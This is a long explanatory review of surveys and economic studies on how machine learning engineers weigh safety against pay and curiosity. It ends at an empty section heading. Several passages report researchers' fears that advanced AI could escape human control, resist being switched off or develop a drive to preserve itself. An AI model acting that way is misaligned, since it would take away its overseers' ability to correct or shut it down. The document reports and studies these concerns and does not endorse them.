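# What motivates rank-and-file machine learning engineers about safety

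## Who are the rank and file, and how can their motives be known?

In machine learning, programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. It underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as older products like credit scores and spam filters. The people who build these systems make many small decisions about them, such as which data to use, which tests to run and which odd results to investigate before a launch. How much they care about safety, compared with pay or the pleasure of a hard problem, is an empirical question that sociologists, labour economists and researchers who study how people work with computers have all taken up. Public debate relies mostly on statements by a few chief executives, which are a poor guide to their staff's motives.

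### The people meant

Rank-and-file practitioners build, train, test or deploy machine learning systems but do not set company strategy. Job titles vary between companies and overlap within them. Research scientists devise new methods and test them experimentally. Machine learning engineers write the code that trains models at scale and keeps them running. Data scientists analyse an organisation's data and use it to build predictive models, often for one purpose such as forecasting demand. Deployment engineers integrate a finished model into a customer's business, under titles like "forward deployed engineer" or "solutions architect".

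Deployment engineers are easy to overlook, and companies want many more of them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted open positions in early March 2026. Technical roles that help customers adopt AI made up 11% of Anthropic's openings, up from 5% a year earlier, and 17% of OpenAI's, up from 11%. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Postings reflect whom a company wants to hire rather than who already works there, and one listing may lead to ten hires or none, but the typical new recruit is probably not a researcher.

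Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Good headcounts for them are scarce. The most reliable comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least four in five of those 5,300 employees had joined in the previous 21 months, so any finding from 2024 about the motives of Anthropic's staff describes mostly different people.

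Nobody outside the frontier labs can say precisely how many rank-and-file practitioners they employ. The research group Epoch AI warns that staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come out sporadically and are hard to verify, since a number in the press may be months old. In March, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed the *Financial Times* report of OpenAI's hiring plan. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* says the company plans to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose company-wide total doesn't show how many people work at DeepMind. All these totals also include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople.

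Most practitioners work elsewhere, at banks, hospitals, retailers, and small software firms. Many adapt a model that another company trained. An engineer at an insurer has no say in how a lab built the model she uses, and the lab's engineers may never learn what the insurer does with it, so questions about responsibility mean different things to the two groups.

Executives have far more power than both. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders own receives a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Other employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. An executive's public remarks about risk also serve a business purpose, because regulators, investors and recruits hear them. An engineer's private opinion has no such audience, so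 it is harder to find out but perhaps more candid.

Dedicated safety staff may have the same rank as other engineers, but the company pays them to work on safety. One example is OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it remains. People who apply for such jobs usually care about safety already, so a sample that includes many of them will overstate how concerned engineers in general are. Dedicated safety staff are also few. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

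Outsiders mistake academic authors for the rank and file more often than they do any other group. Academics study the same systems and may have taught the people who build them. But professors do not ship products, answer to product managers or hold shares whose value depends on the next launch. Universities also reward them for publishing, which many company engineers never attempt.

### Two senses of "safety"

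People in this field use "safety" in two ways and often talk past each other. The broad use covers everyday harms, such as a hiring model that marks down women, a chatbot that invents a medical dose, or a scammer who uses a voice generator. Companies tend to call work on these harms "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and related issues. The narrow use means preventing catastrophe from advanced systems, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. The two overlap, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could help a petty thief or help take down a power grid.

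An engineer can care a great deal about losing control of AI and hardly at all about biased loan decisions, or the reverse. Much of this difference comes from forecasts, and engineers who disagree may have the same values. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at nearly everything within a few years has good reason to put loss of control first, while someone who expects the technology to level off can dismiss that risk in good conscience.

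Engineers' motives also depend on their daily work. An engineer on a lending model can look up applicants the model wrongly refused, while one who makes training runs 3% faster at a frontier lab adds slightly to a danger that has no victims yet, and shares that contribution with thousands of colleagues. Engineers also differ in how they treat small probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people comes to a million expected deaths. Some engineers find that calculation decisive, while others distrust any calculation that starts from a guessed probability.

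"Are you worried about AI safety?" is a bad question for studying engineers' motives, because a yes could come from someone who fears human extinction or from someone who fears a privacy fine. Likewise, an engineer's resignation over a surveillance contract doesn't show what they think about superhuman AI.

### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what people say they value or would do. A revealed preference is what their choices, such as taking or leaving a job, imply they value. Economists generally trust choices more, because people have to give something up to make a choice but not to state a preference.

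Job moves are good evidence of what people will do but rather weak evidence of why. Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer that she would give up a fifth of her salary to avoid harmful work, and a month later she accepts her best-paid offer, from a frontier lab. Her choice contradicts what she said only if she had a less harmful offer, could tell which was which, and regarded the lab as the harmful one. She may have joined because she thinks careful people ought to work there. An engineer who has never thought about risk would make the same move. A job also combines a salary with particular colleagues, a city, a visa and access to enormous computing power, and accepting it does not reveal which of these the person took it for.

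Experiments can separate the effects of job features that usually come together. In a choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary job offers and randomly vary the pay, the project and the risk of harm. Because the features are combined at random, the difference in how often people pick offers with and without a given feature measures its effect on their choices. The offers are imaginary, so this is still stated preference. In a field experiment, researchers might give ethics training to a random half of a company's teams and then compare what the two halves build, but employers rarely allow this. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found two controlled experiments among 161 studies, compared with 106 studies that used interviews.

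Interviews are the best way to learn how a motive works, because an engineer can describe when a doubt arose, whom she told and what her manager did next. They can't establish percentages, since a couple of dozen volunteers don't represent the profession. The wish to look good is also strongest in interviews. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and its direction depends on who is listening. An engineer may exaggerate her scruples to an academic who studies ethics and understate them in front of teammates who pride themselves on speed.

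Researchers can get around part of this problem by giving half of a sample four harmless statements and asking only how many are true of them, not which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety problem at work". If the first group averages 1.6 true statements and the second 1.9, about 30% of people have kept quiet, and no individual has admitted to it. The method is less precise than a direct question, so it needs a far larger sample than a single team or a small lab can supply.

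Engineers who answer a researcher's questions worry more about being fired than about being embarrassed. In a specialised workforce, a job title, an office and a joining date can identify someone even after a researcher has removed the name. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, but OpenAI defended the decision. Whoever is right, the case is likely to make employees more wary of answering a stranger's questionnaire.

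Public protest is harder to dismiss as empty talk, because people who sign an open letter under their own names accept some risk. The number of signatures gives a minimum for how many employees object strongly enough to say so in public, but no maximum, because colleagues who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid, or disliked part of its wording. Those who did sign agreed to a compromise text, and may have had quite different reasons for signing.

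### Who replies

Even a well-worded, anonymous survey can give badly wrong results if the people who answer differ from those who do not. This non-response bias can be surprisingly large.

A survey can overstate how many practitioners are worried about a risk if worried people are more likely to reply. For example, if 30% of 10,000 practitioners are worried, there are 3,000 worried people and 7,000 unworried ones. A researcher invites them all, and 10% of the worried reply, compared with 5% of the rest, because the worried find the topic more interesting. The researcher receives 300 replies from worried people and 350 from unworried people. Worried people make up 46% of the replies (300 ÷ 650), although they are 30% of the practitioners.

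A bigger mailing would not help. If *p* is the true share of worried people and *k* is how many times likelier they are to reply, the share among the replies is

*kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

The formula includes neither the number of invitations nor the overall response rate, so sending 100,000 invitations would still give 46%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. The usual margin for 650 replies is about four percentage points either way. The researcher would therefore report a range of roughly 42% to 50%, and the true figure would be well outside that range.

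The bias can also run the other way. If worried employees avoid drawing attention to themselves and reply half as often as the unworried, *k* is one half and the same population produces a figure of 18%. Inside a company where people fear for their jobs, this error may be more likely. *k* cannot be calculated from the 650 replies alone, so the true share could be anything from 3%, if everyone who did not reply is unworried, to 96.5%, if everyone who did not reply is worried.

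Researchers can partly correct for non-response. They can compare people who answered at once with those who needed three reminders, assuming that late repliers resemble people who never reply. They can pay a small random group of non-repliers to take part. They can also give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample, such as women or junior staff. But no one keeps records of how worried engineers are, so researchers can't weight by worry itself, and weighting by group works only if the worried and the unworried within each group reply at the same rate.

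### The people whom surveys miss

The main difficulty in surveying machine learning practitioners is finding them to invite, because there is no public register of them as there is of doctors. Researchers usually work from lists of people who have published papers. For a University College London survey that ran in June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited authors from a server for research papers, and 77% of those who took part worked in universities or research organisations. Among the other surveys they describe, one recruited 2,778 contributors to major conferences and journals, and another recruited 475 members of a learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. An engineer who neither publishes nor joins such societies will not be in any of these samples. The samples do include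 company researchers, but a respondent grouped under a heading like "industry" could work at OpenAI or at a three-person consultancy.

Surveys of verified frontier-lab employees are much rarer because researchers need a work email address or a staff badge to confirm that someone works at a lab, and nervous employees want to withhold that information. An outside body could check each person's employment and then destroy the link between names and answers, but employees would have to trust it. The companies could draw a random sample from their complete staff lists, but their employees might doubt the promise of anonymity, and the company would decide which results to publish. The evidence about lab employees is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from job moves, open letters and former employees, who are freer to talk but also have a departure to justify.

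## What risks do machine learning practitioners worry about?

AI researchers who answer surveys mostly worry about how people will use the technology, and only a few percent name human extinction as their greatest fear. When asked for a probability, the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. These results measure different things, though people on opposite sides of the AI debate can each quote one of them. Neither reveals much about engineers at frontier labs.

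### The worry that comes to mind first

In a 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers since 2020, and offered no payment. Recipients started 7,595 surveys, which gives the published response rate of 7.6%, but the analysis uses only 4,260 completed surveys, about 4.3% of the invitations. The team sorted 3,718 answers to the question by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

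Even the most common worry, deliberate malicious use, made up just 10.6% of answers. Incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) followed. Bias made up 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. Existential risk, which covered fears that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, made up only 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come from how people deploy it.

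The 3.4% figure for catastrophe depends on how the coders categorized answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified lack of safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, although someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI may well have a catastrophe in mind. The five categories add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower, because one answer can count in several categories and some people who write about alignment mean everyday failures. So catastrophe is the chief worry of between 3% and 12% of these researchers. Even 12% is well below the nearly one quarter of answers that concern other people's use of AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use).

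An engineer can worry about misuse but consider other people responsible for it. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of this "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Yet two thirds of their respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for the real-world effects.

Researchers remain optimistic about AI despite their worries. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Despite this difference, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible harms.

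Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found a similar mixture of views among 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they invited. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public.

Practitioners may nonetheless care less than other people about everyday harms. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2022) found that AI practitioners rated responsible AI values as less important, on average, than a representative sample of Americans did. The gender make-up of the workforce could be a factor. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, where 81% of respondents were men, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men.

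### When a survey asks for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers several times since 2016, asking for numerical answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and paid those who took part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

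All respondents considered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming it will exist one day, they estimated the probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad. Each also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

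| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |

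The median in the second row is 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity. This can happen because different people answered the two questions and people tend to give round numbers. The shares answering 10% or more, 47% and 51%, are close enough for chance to explain the gap, but the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or higher. The third column is therefore a better summary than the medians. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the danger at 10% or more.

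Most of these people (68%) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%, then dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, both at 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, just below biased systems that make injustice worse. Critics accuse the survey of fixating on extinction, but the order of concerns is much the same as in O'Donovan and colleagues'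 survey.

In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, so someone who cares only about bias could agree.

Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

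*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier survey, from 2019, in which 524 of 2,652 researchers invited from two leading conferences took part. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They objected less to other military work, particularly logistics software. Strong majorities wanted safety research to have higher priority and institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication. Saying that colleagues should not build a weapon is a stronger commitment than naming a worry, but it is easy for people who have not been asked to build one.

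### How both results can be true

The 3% and 5% figures measure different things. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 3% of respondents named existential risk first, while Grace and colleagues asked respondents for the probability of extinction and got a median answer of 5%. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but was certain that forged videos were already distorting elections, they would all name misinformation in the first survey. The share naming existential risk first would then be 0%, and the median in the second survey would still be 5%.

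O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers only for their greatest worry. The 3.4% who named extinction therefore exclude anyone who ranked it second, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers take the risk seriously. Grace and colleagues instead asked about a list of eleven scenarios, and more than 30% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about each one. A list can overstate concern, because respondents can choose "substantial concern" for every scenario, including those they had never considered. "Concern" is also ambiguous, as Grace and colleagues point out, because a scenario may deserve it for being likely or for being disastrous.

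The open-ended question is probably the better guide to motives, because a worry that someone raises without prompting is more likely to be on her mind when she decides whether to delay a launch. But this is a guess, since neither team linked respondents' worries to anything they did at work.

### Why researchers disagree about catastrophe

Researchers disagree partly about what future AI will be like. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop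 a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution.

77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, since someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and that specialists should still look into it.

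Field also tested how well people knew the ideas behind the fear. One is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the least concerned tended to know least. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. The evidence for this is thin, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, which would strengthen the link between knowledge and concern.

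Practitioners' worries also vary with their expectations about the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed while 24% disagreed. The survey left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The doubters named hype more often (10% compared with 2%).

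Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. So belief in very powerful AI goes with both more fear of it and more eagerness to build it. An engineer can therefore be enthusiastic about the work and still take the danger seriously.

### The dispute over the probability questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from several researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, objecting that many of them start from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Only the fourth question in the table includes this assumption in its wording, and the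 other three produced similar or higher numbers, so the assumption can't explain the result.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam raises a stronger objection. He took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Of two people who answer 5%, one may be imagining an engineered plague and the other a slow loss of political power. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace accepts that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and notes that AI researchers often seem to worry more about other outcomes.

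O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts at all, arguing that it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues warn that their own respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. They describe an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

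Grace doubts that this undermines the survey, because AI Impacts knows of only one such result, and someone who really believes in a one-in-a-million chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Grace's main defence is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses from thousands of researchers refute that. This defence is sound, but it supports only the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously, and gives no reason to treat 5% as an estimate of the risk itself.

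The other dispute is about who replies to surveys. When Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, a reader objected that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. Self-selection can have a large effect. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the first extinction question, the median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%.

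AI Impacts took more care to avoid drawing mainly people interested in AI safety. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result.

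Some researchers also stay away because the survey annoys them, as Dietterich did. Their absence could have shifted the exact median, but it is unlikely to explain the finding that concern is common. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The true median would be below 5% if researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else (58 ÷ 42), for example at rates of 17.4% and 12.6%. Gaps of that size do occur, since women replied at about two thirds of the average rate. But if only one in ten researchers held that view, they would have to have been twelve times as likely to reply, which is hard to believe.

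AI Impacts makes the same complaint about O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey had a much lower response rate and who did not report efforts to reduce non-response bias. The study's main result still holds under a similar check. If people whose top worry is existential risk were half as likely to reply as others, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there would presumably have put more weight on discrimination and similar harms.

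### Company researchers and frontier labs

Only 23% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, about 980 people, worked in industry or government. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of the two groups, 43% in industry and 47% in universities, wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission to use their work as training data. The smaller gaps deserve little weight, because comparing two groups on 51 categories should produce two or three statistically significant differences by chance.

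Field's sample contains at most 18 people from industry. On a 1-to-5 scale, they agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), and disagreed more strongly that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). With so few people, a few different replies could erase either gap. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers in both industry and academia gave a median probability of at least 5% to extinction or disempowerment.

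All these answers may be out of date. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Newer evidence suggests more concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that concern has risen. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 international experts through a Delphi study, which puts questions to a panel in repeated rounds. The panel is useful for ranking risks,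 but its members are not a sample of working engineers.

None of these surveys gives a percentage for engineers at frontier labs, and it isn't clear whether the published figures overstate or understate their concern. People who join a lab are probably more likely than other researchers to expect AGI, and in O'Donovan and colleagues' data that belief goes with both more fear of catastrophe and more haste. Lab employees also have salaries and shares that depend on the technology, which could lead them to play down its risks, and they see unreleased models, which could alarm or reassure them. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary, show that concern inside the labs is far from rare, although some signatories are chief scientists and company founders rather than rank and file.

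## How do engineers weigh pay, curiosity and conscience?

An engineer can name a worry without giving anything up, so surveys of worries can't measure what she would sacrifice to avoid adding to the danger. Economists study this through pay. In 1776 Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers and dancers partly to the disgrace of performing for money, and expected their pay to fall if opinion softened, because more people would apply. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) traces the idea that workers avoid immoral jobs back to this passage. The modern term is "compensating differential", meaning a pay difference that makes up for a job's better or worse non-financial features.

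### What one engineer's choice reveals

An engineer will take a less objectionable job over a better-paid, more objectionable one if its non-financial advantages are worth at least the difference in pay to her.

Suppose an engineer has offers of $600,000 a year from a company whose work troubles her and $450,000 from one whose work does not, so the pay gap *m* is $150,000. If she takes the lower offer, its other advantages must be worth at least $150,000 a year to her. If she takes the higher one, they are worth less than that, but could still be worth $140,000. An engineer who accepts her best-paid offer may therefore still have strong scruples. Tax also reduces the sacrifice, since if she keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, taking the lower offer means giving up $90,000 a year in take-home pay.

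Curiosity can change the decision. The same engineer might be willing to give up $200,000 a year to avoid the troubling work, but also value the troubling company's more interesting technical problems at $80,000. On balance, she would then give up only $120,000 to work elsewhere, which is less than the pay gap between the two offers, so she joins the troubling company. An onlooker would probably say that she did it for the money, but she would have turned the job down if both had been equally interesting.

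Conscience may even lead an engineer to take a job that other people object to. For example, an engineer who believes careful people should work at the most dangerous companies may accept less pay to join one.

### Why common scruples may not affect pay

The pay gap between objectionable and unobjectionable jobs reflects only the scruples of the marginal worker, the last person employers have to persuade, so it doesn't measure the scruples of the profession as a whole.

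Suppose there are 1,000 equally able engineers and 1,000 jobs, 300 of which are objectionable. The objectionable work doesn't bother 400 of the engineers, while the other 600 would demand at least $100,000 extra to do it. Companies can fill all 300 objectionable jobs from the 400 who don't mind, so a company that offered a premium would have more applicants than it needed and could drop it. The pay gap between objectionable and other jobs is therefore zero even though 60% of engineers care a great deal, and it would still be zero if each of them demanded a million dollars.

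Now suppose there are 450 objectionable jobs. Only 400 engineers would do the work for no premium, so the companies also have to hire the 50 reluctant engineers who demand the least. The premium rises to the highest amount any of those 50 demands, perhaps $110,000. Unless companies can tell which engineers are reluctant, they pay it to all 450. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of engineers who would do objectionable work for a premium of *x* or less, and *s* is the share of jobs that are objectionable, the premium is the smallest *x* for which *F*(*x*) is at least *s*.

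Schneider and colleagues derive the same result from a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θI* ≥ *u*,

where *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of effort, *I* how immoral people consider the job, *θ* how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and *u* the value of her best alternative. The lowest wage she will accept is therefore *u* + *c* + *θI*. The model also predicts who ends up in the job, because workers with a low *θ* ask for the least and get hired. Objectionable work then goes to the people whom it bothers least.

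In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach distinguish between the extra pay an individual scientist would require to give up publishing and the extra pay employers end up offering in the market. They point out that a company may be able to keep its research secret without paying much more if it attracts scientists who care little about publishing.

A small pay gap can also mean that a good working condition is cheap to provide. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives an example in which men prefer coffee in the break room and women prefer tea. If both cost the employer the same, even strong preferences don't affect pay. Letting engineers opt out of military projects might also be cheap at a large company with plenty of other work.

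Objectionable industries may pay more for reasons other than compensating workers for moral qualms. They may be more profitable, offer less job security or need rarer skills. The better studies try to rule out these explanations.

### Paying for interesting work

Much of the evidence on curiosity concerns scientists' freedom to publish, which is a rough stand-in for interesting work. Comparing the salaries of scientists who may and may not publish is misleading because the most able scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. For example, a star might be offered $110,000 with the right to publish or $120,000 without it, while an ordinary scientist is offered $80,000 with it or $90,000 without. If the star takes the job with publishing and the ordinary scientist takes the one without, publishing appears to raise pay by $20,000, even though each scientist was offered $10,000 less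 for the job that allowed it.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing the multiple job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received before accepting one. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed more science paid less, even when Stern excluded offers from universities. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person. Because the offers were for real jobs, the study is stronger evidence than a questionnaire. But they were made to biologists more than twenty years ago, and they show how much less the jobs with more scientific freedom paid, though some of the biologists may not have wanted that freedom.

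Many scientists would not accept lower pay to be able to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade publishing against pay. Some would not give up publishing for virtually any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who valued recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give it up, while those who cared more about money required less.

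The indifferent third can make a large difference to pay. Secretive companies that need only a few scientists can hire from this group without paying a premium, but those that need many will have to pay the premium that Stern observed.

Scientists also sort themselves between universities and companies before any employer makes an offer. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 PhD students about their "taste for science", which includes a desire for independence, publishing, recognition and basic research. Students who preferred careers in industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary than those who preferred universities. Engineers at companies may therefore have different motives from the academics who dominate surveys of AI researchers.

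In their study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach note that someone who accepts lower pay in order to publish may be building a reputation that will earn her more later. Similarly, an engineer who takes a pay cut to work on a famous model may want it on her CV, or she may simply enjoy the work, and we can't tell which from her salary alone.

### What AI professionals said about Pentagon work in 2020

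Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI professionals about both interest and conscience. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020, and only 160 (4%) replied. Of those who gave a view on working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

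In the survey's best-known finding, 78 people chose from a list of benefits of such work, and interesting problems were the most popular choice. When Aiken and colleagues asked people to give the most convincing reason in their own words, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. The moral options on the list, such as civic duty or the chance to influence the department, were narrower than "doing good", which may be why fewer people chose them. So the survey doesn't establish that curiosity matters more to AI professionals than conscience.

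Conscience was more prominent among the reasons to refuse. When respondents gave reasons in their own words, 59% mentioned a fear of doing harm. Discomfort with how the department might use the work ranked first on the list of downsides, ahead of paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told 118 people that their employer was considering a bid for a Pentagon contract, and randomly varied what the contract was for. Of the 21 people told the project would predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 told it would make American soldiers more effective with augmented-reality headsets. The groups were too small to give precise percentages, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work is too large to attribute to chance.

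When offered a battlefield project, people most often said they would avoid working on it. Very few considered resigning or protesting in public. An engineer at a large company can often move to another project and keep her salary, so some acts of conscience don't show up in pay data.

Respondents also knew less about their work than they needed to act on their principles. Almost all of the 74 who answered agreed that they regularly think about the possible consequences of the technology they work on. Yet only 31% knew more than half of the time who was funding their projects, and people can't demand extra pay for a feature of a job that they don't know about.

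These answers predate ChatGPT and the present scale of military interest in AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares them with a second survey from around the same time, in which most technology professionals were also comfortable working on Pentagon projects. But people with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply, and Aiken and colleagues call their results a first step. They asked whether people were willing to do the work, but not how much pay would change their answers.

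### Do people accept less from responsible employers?

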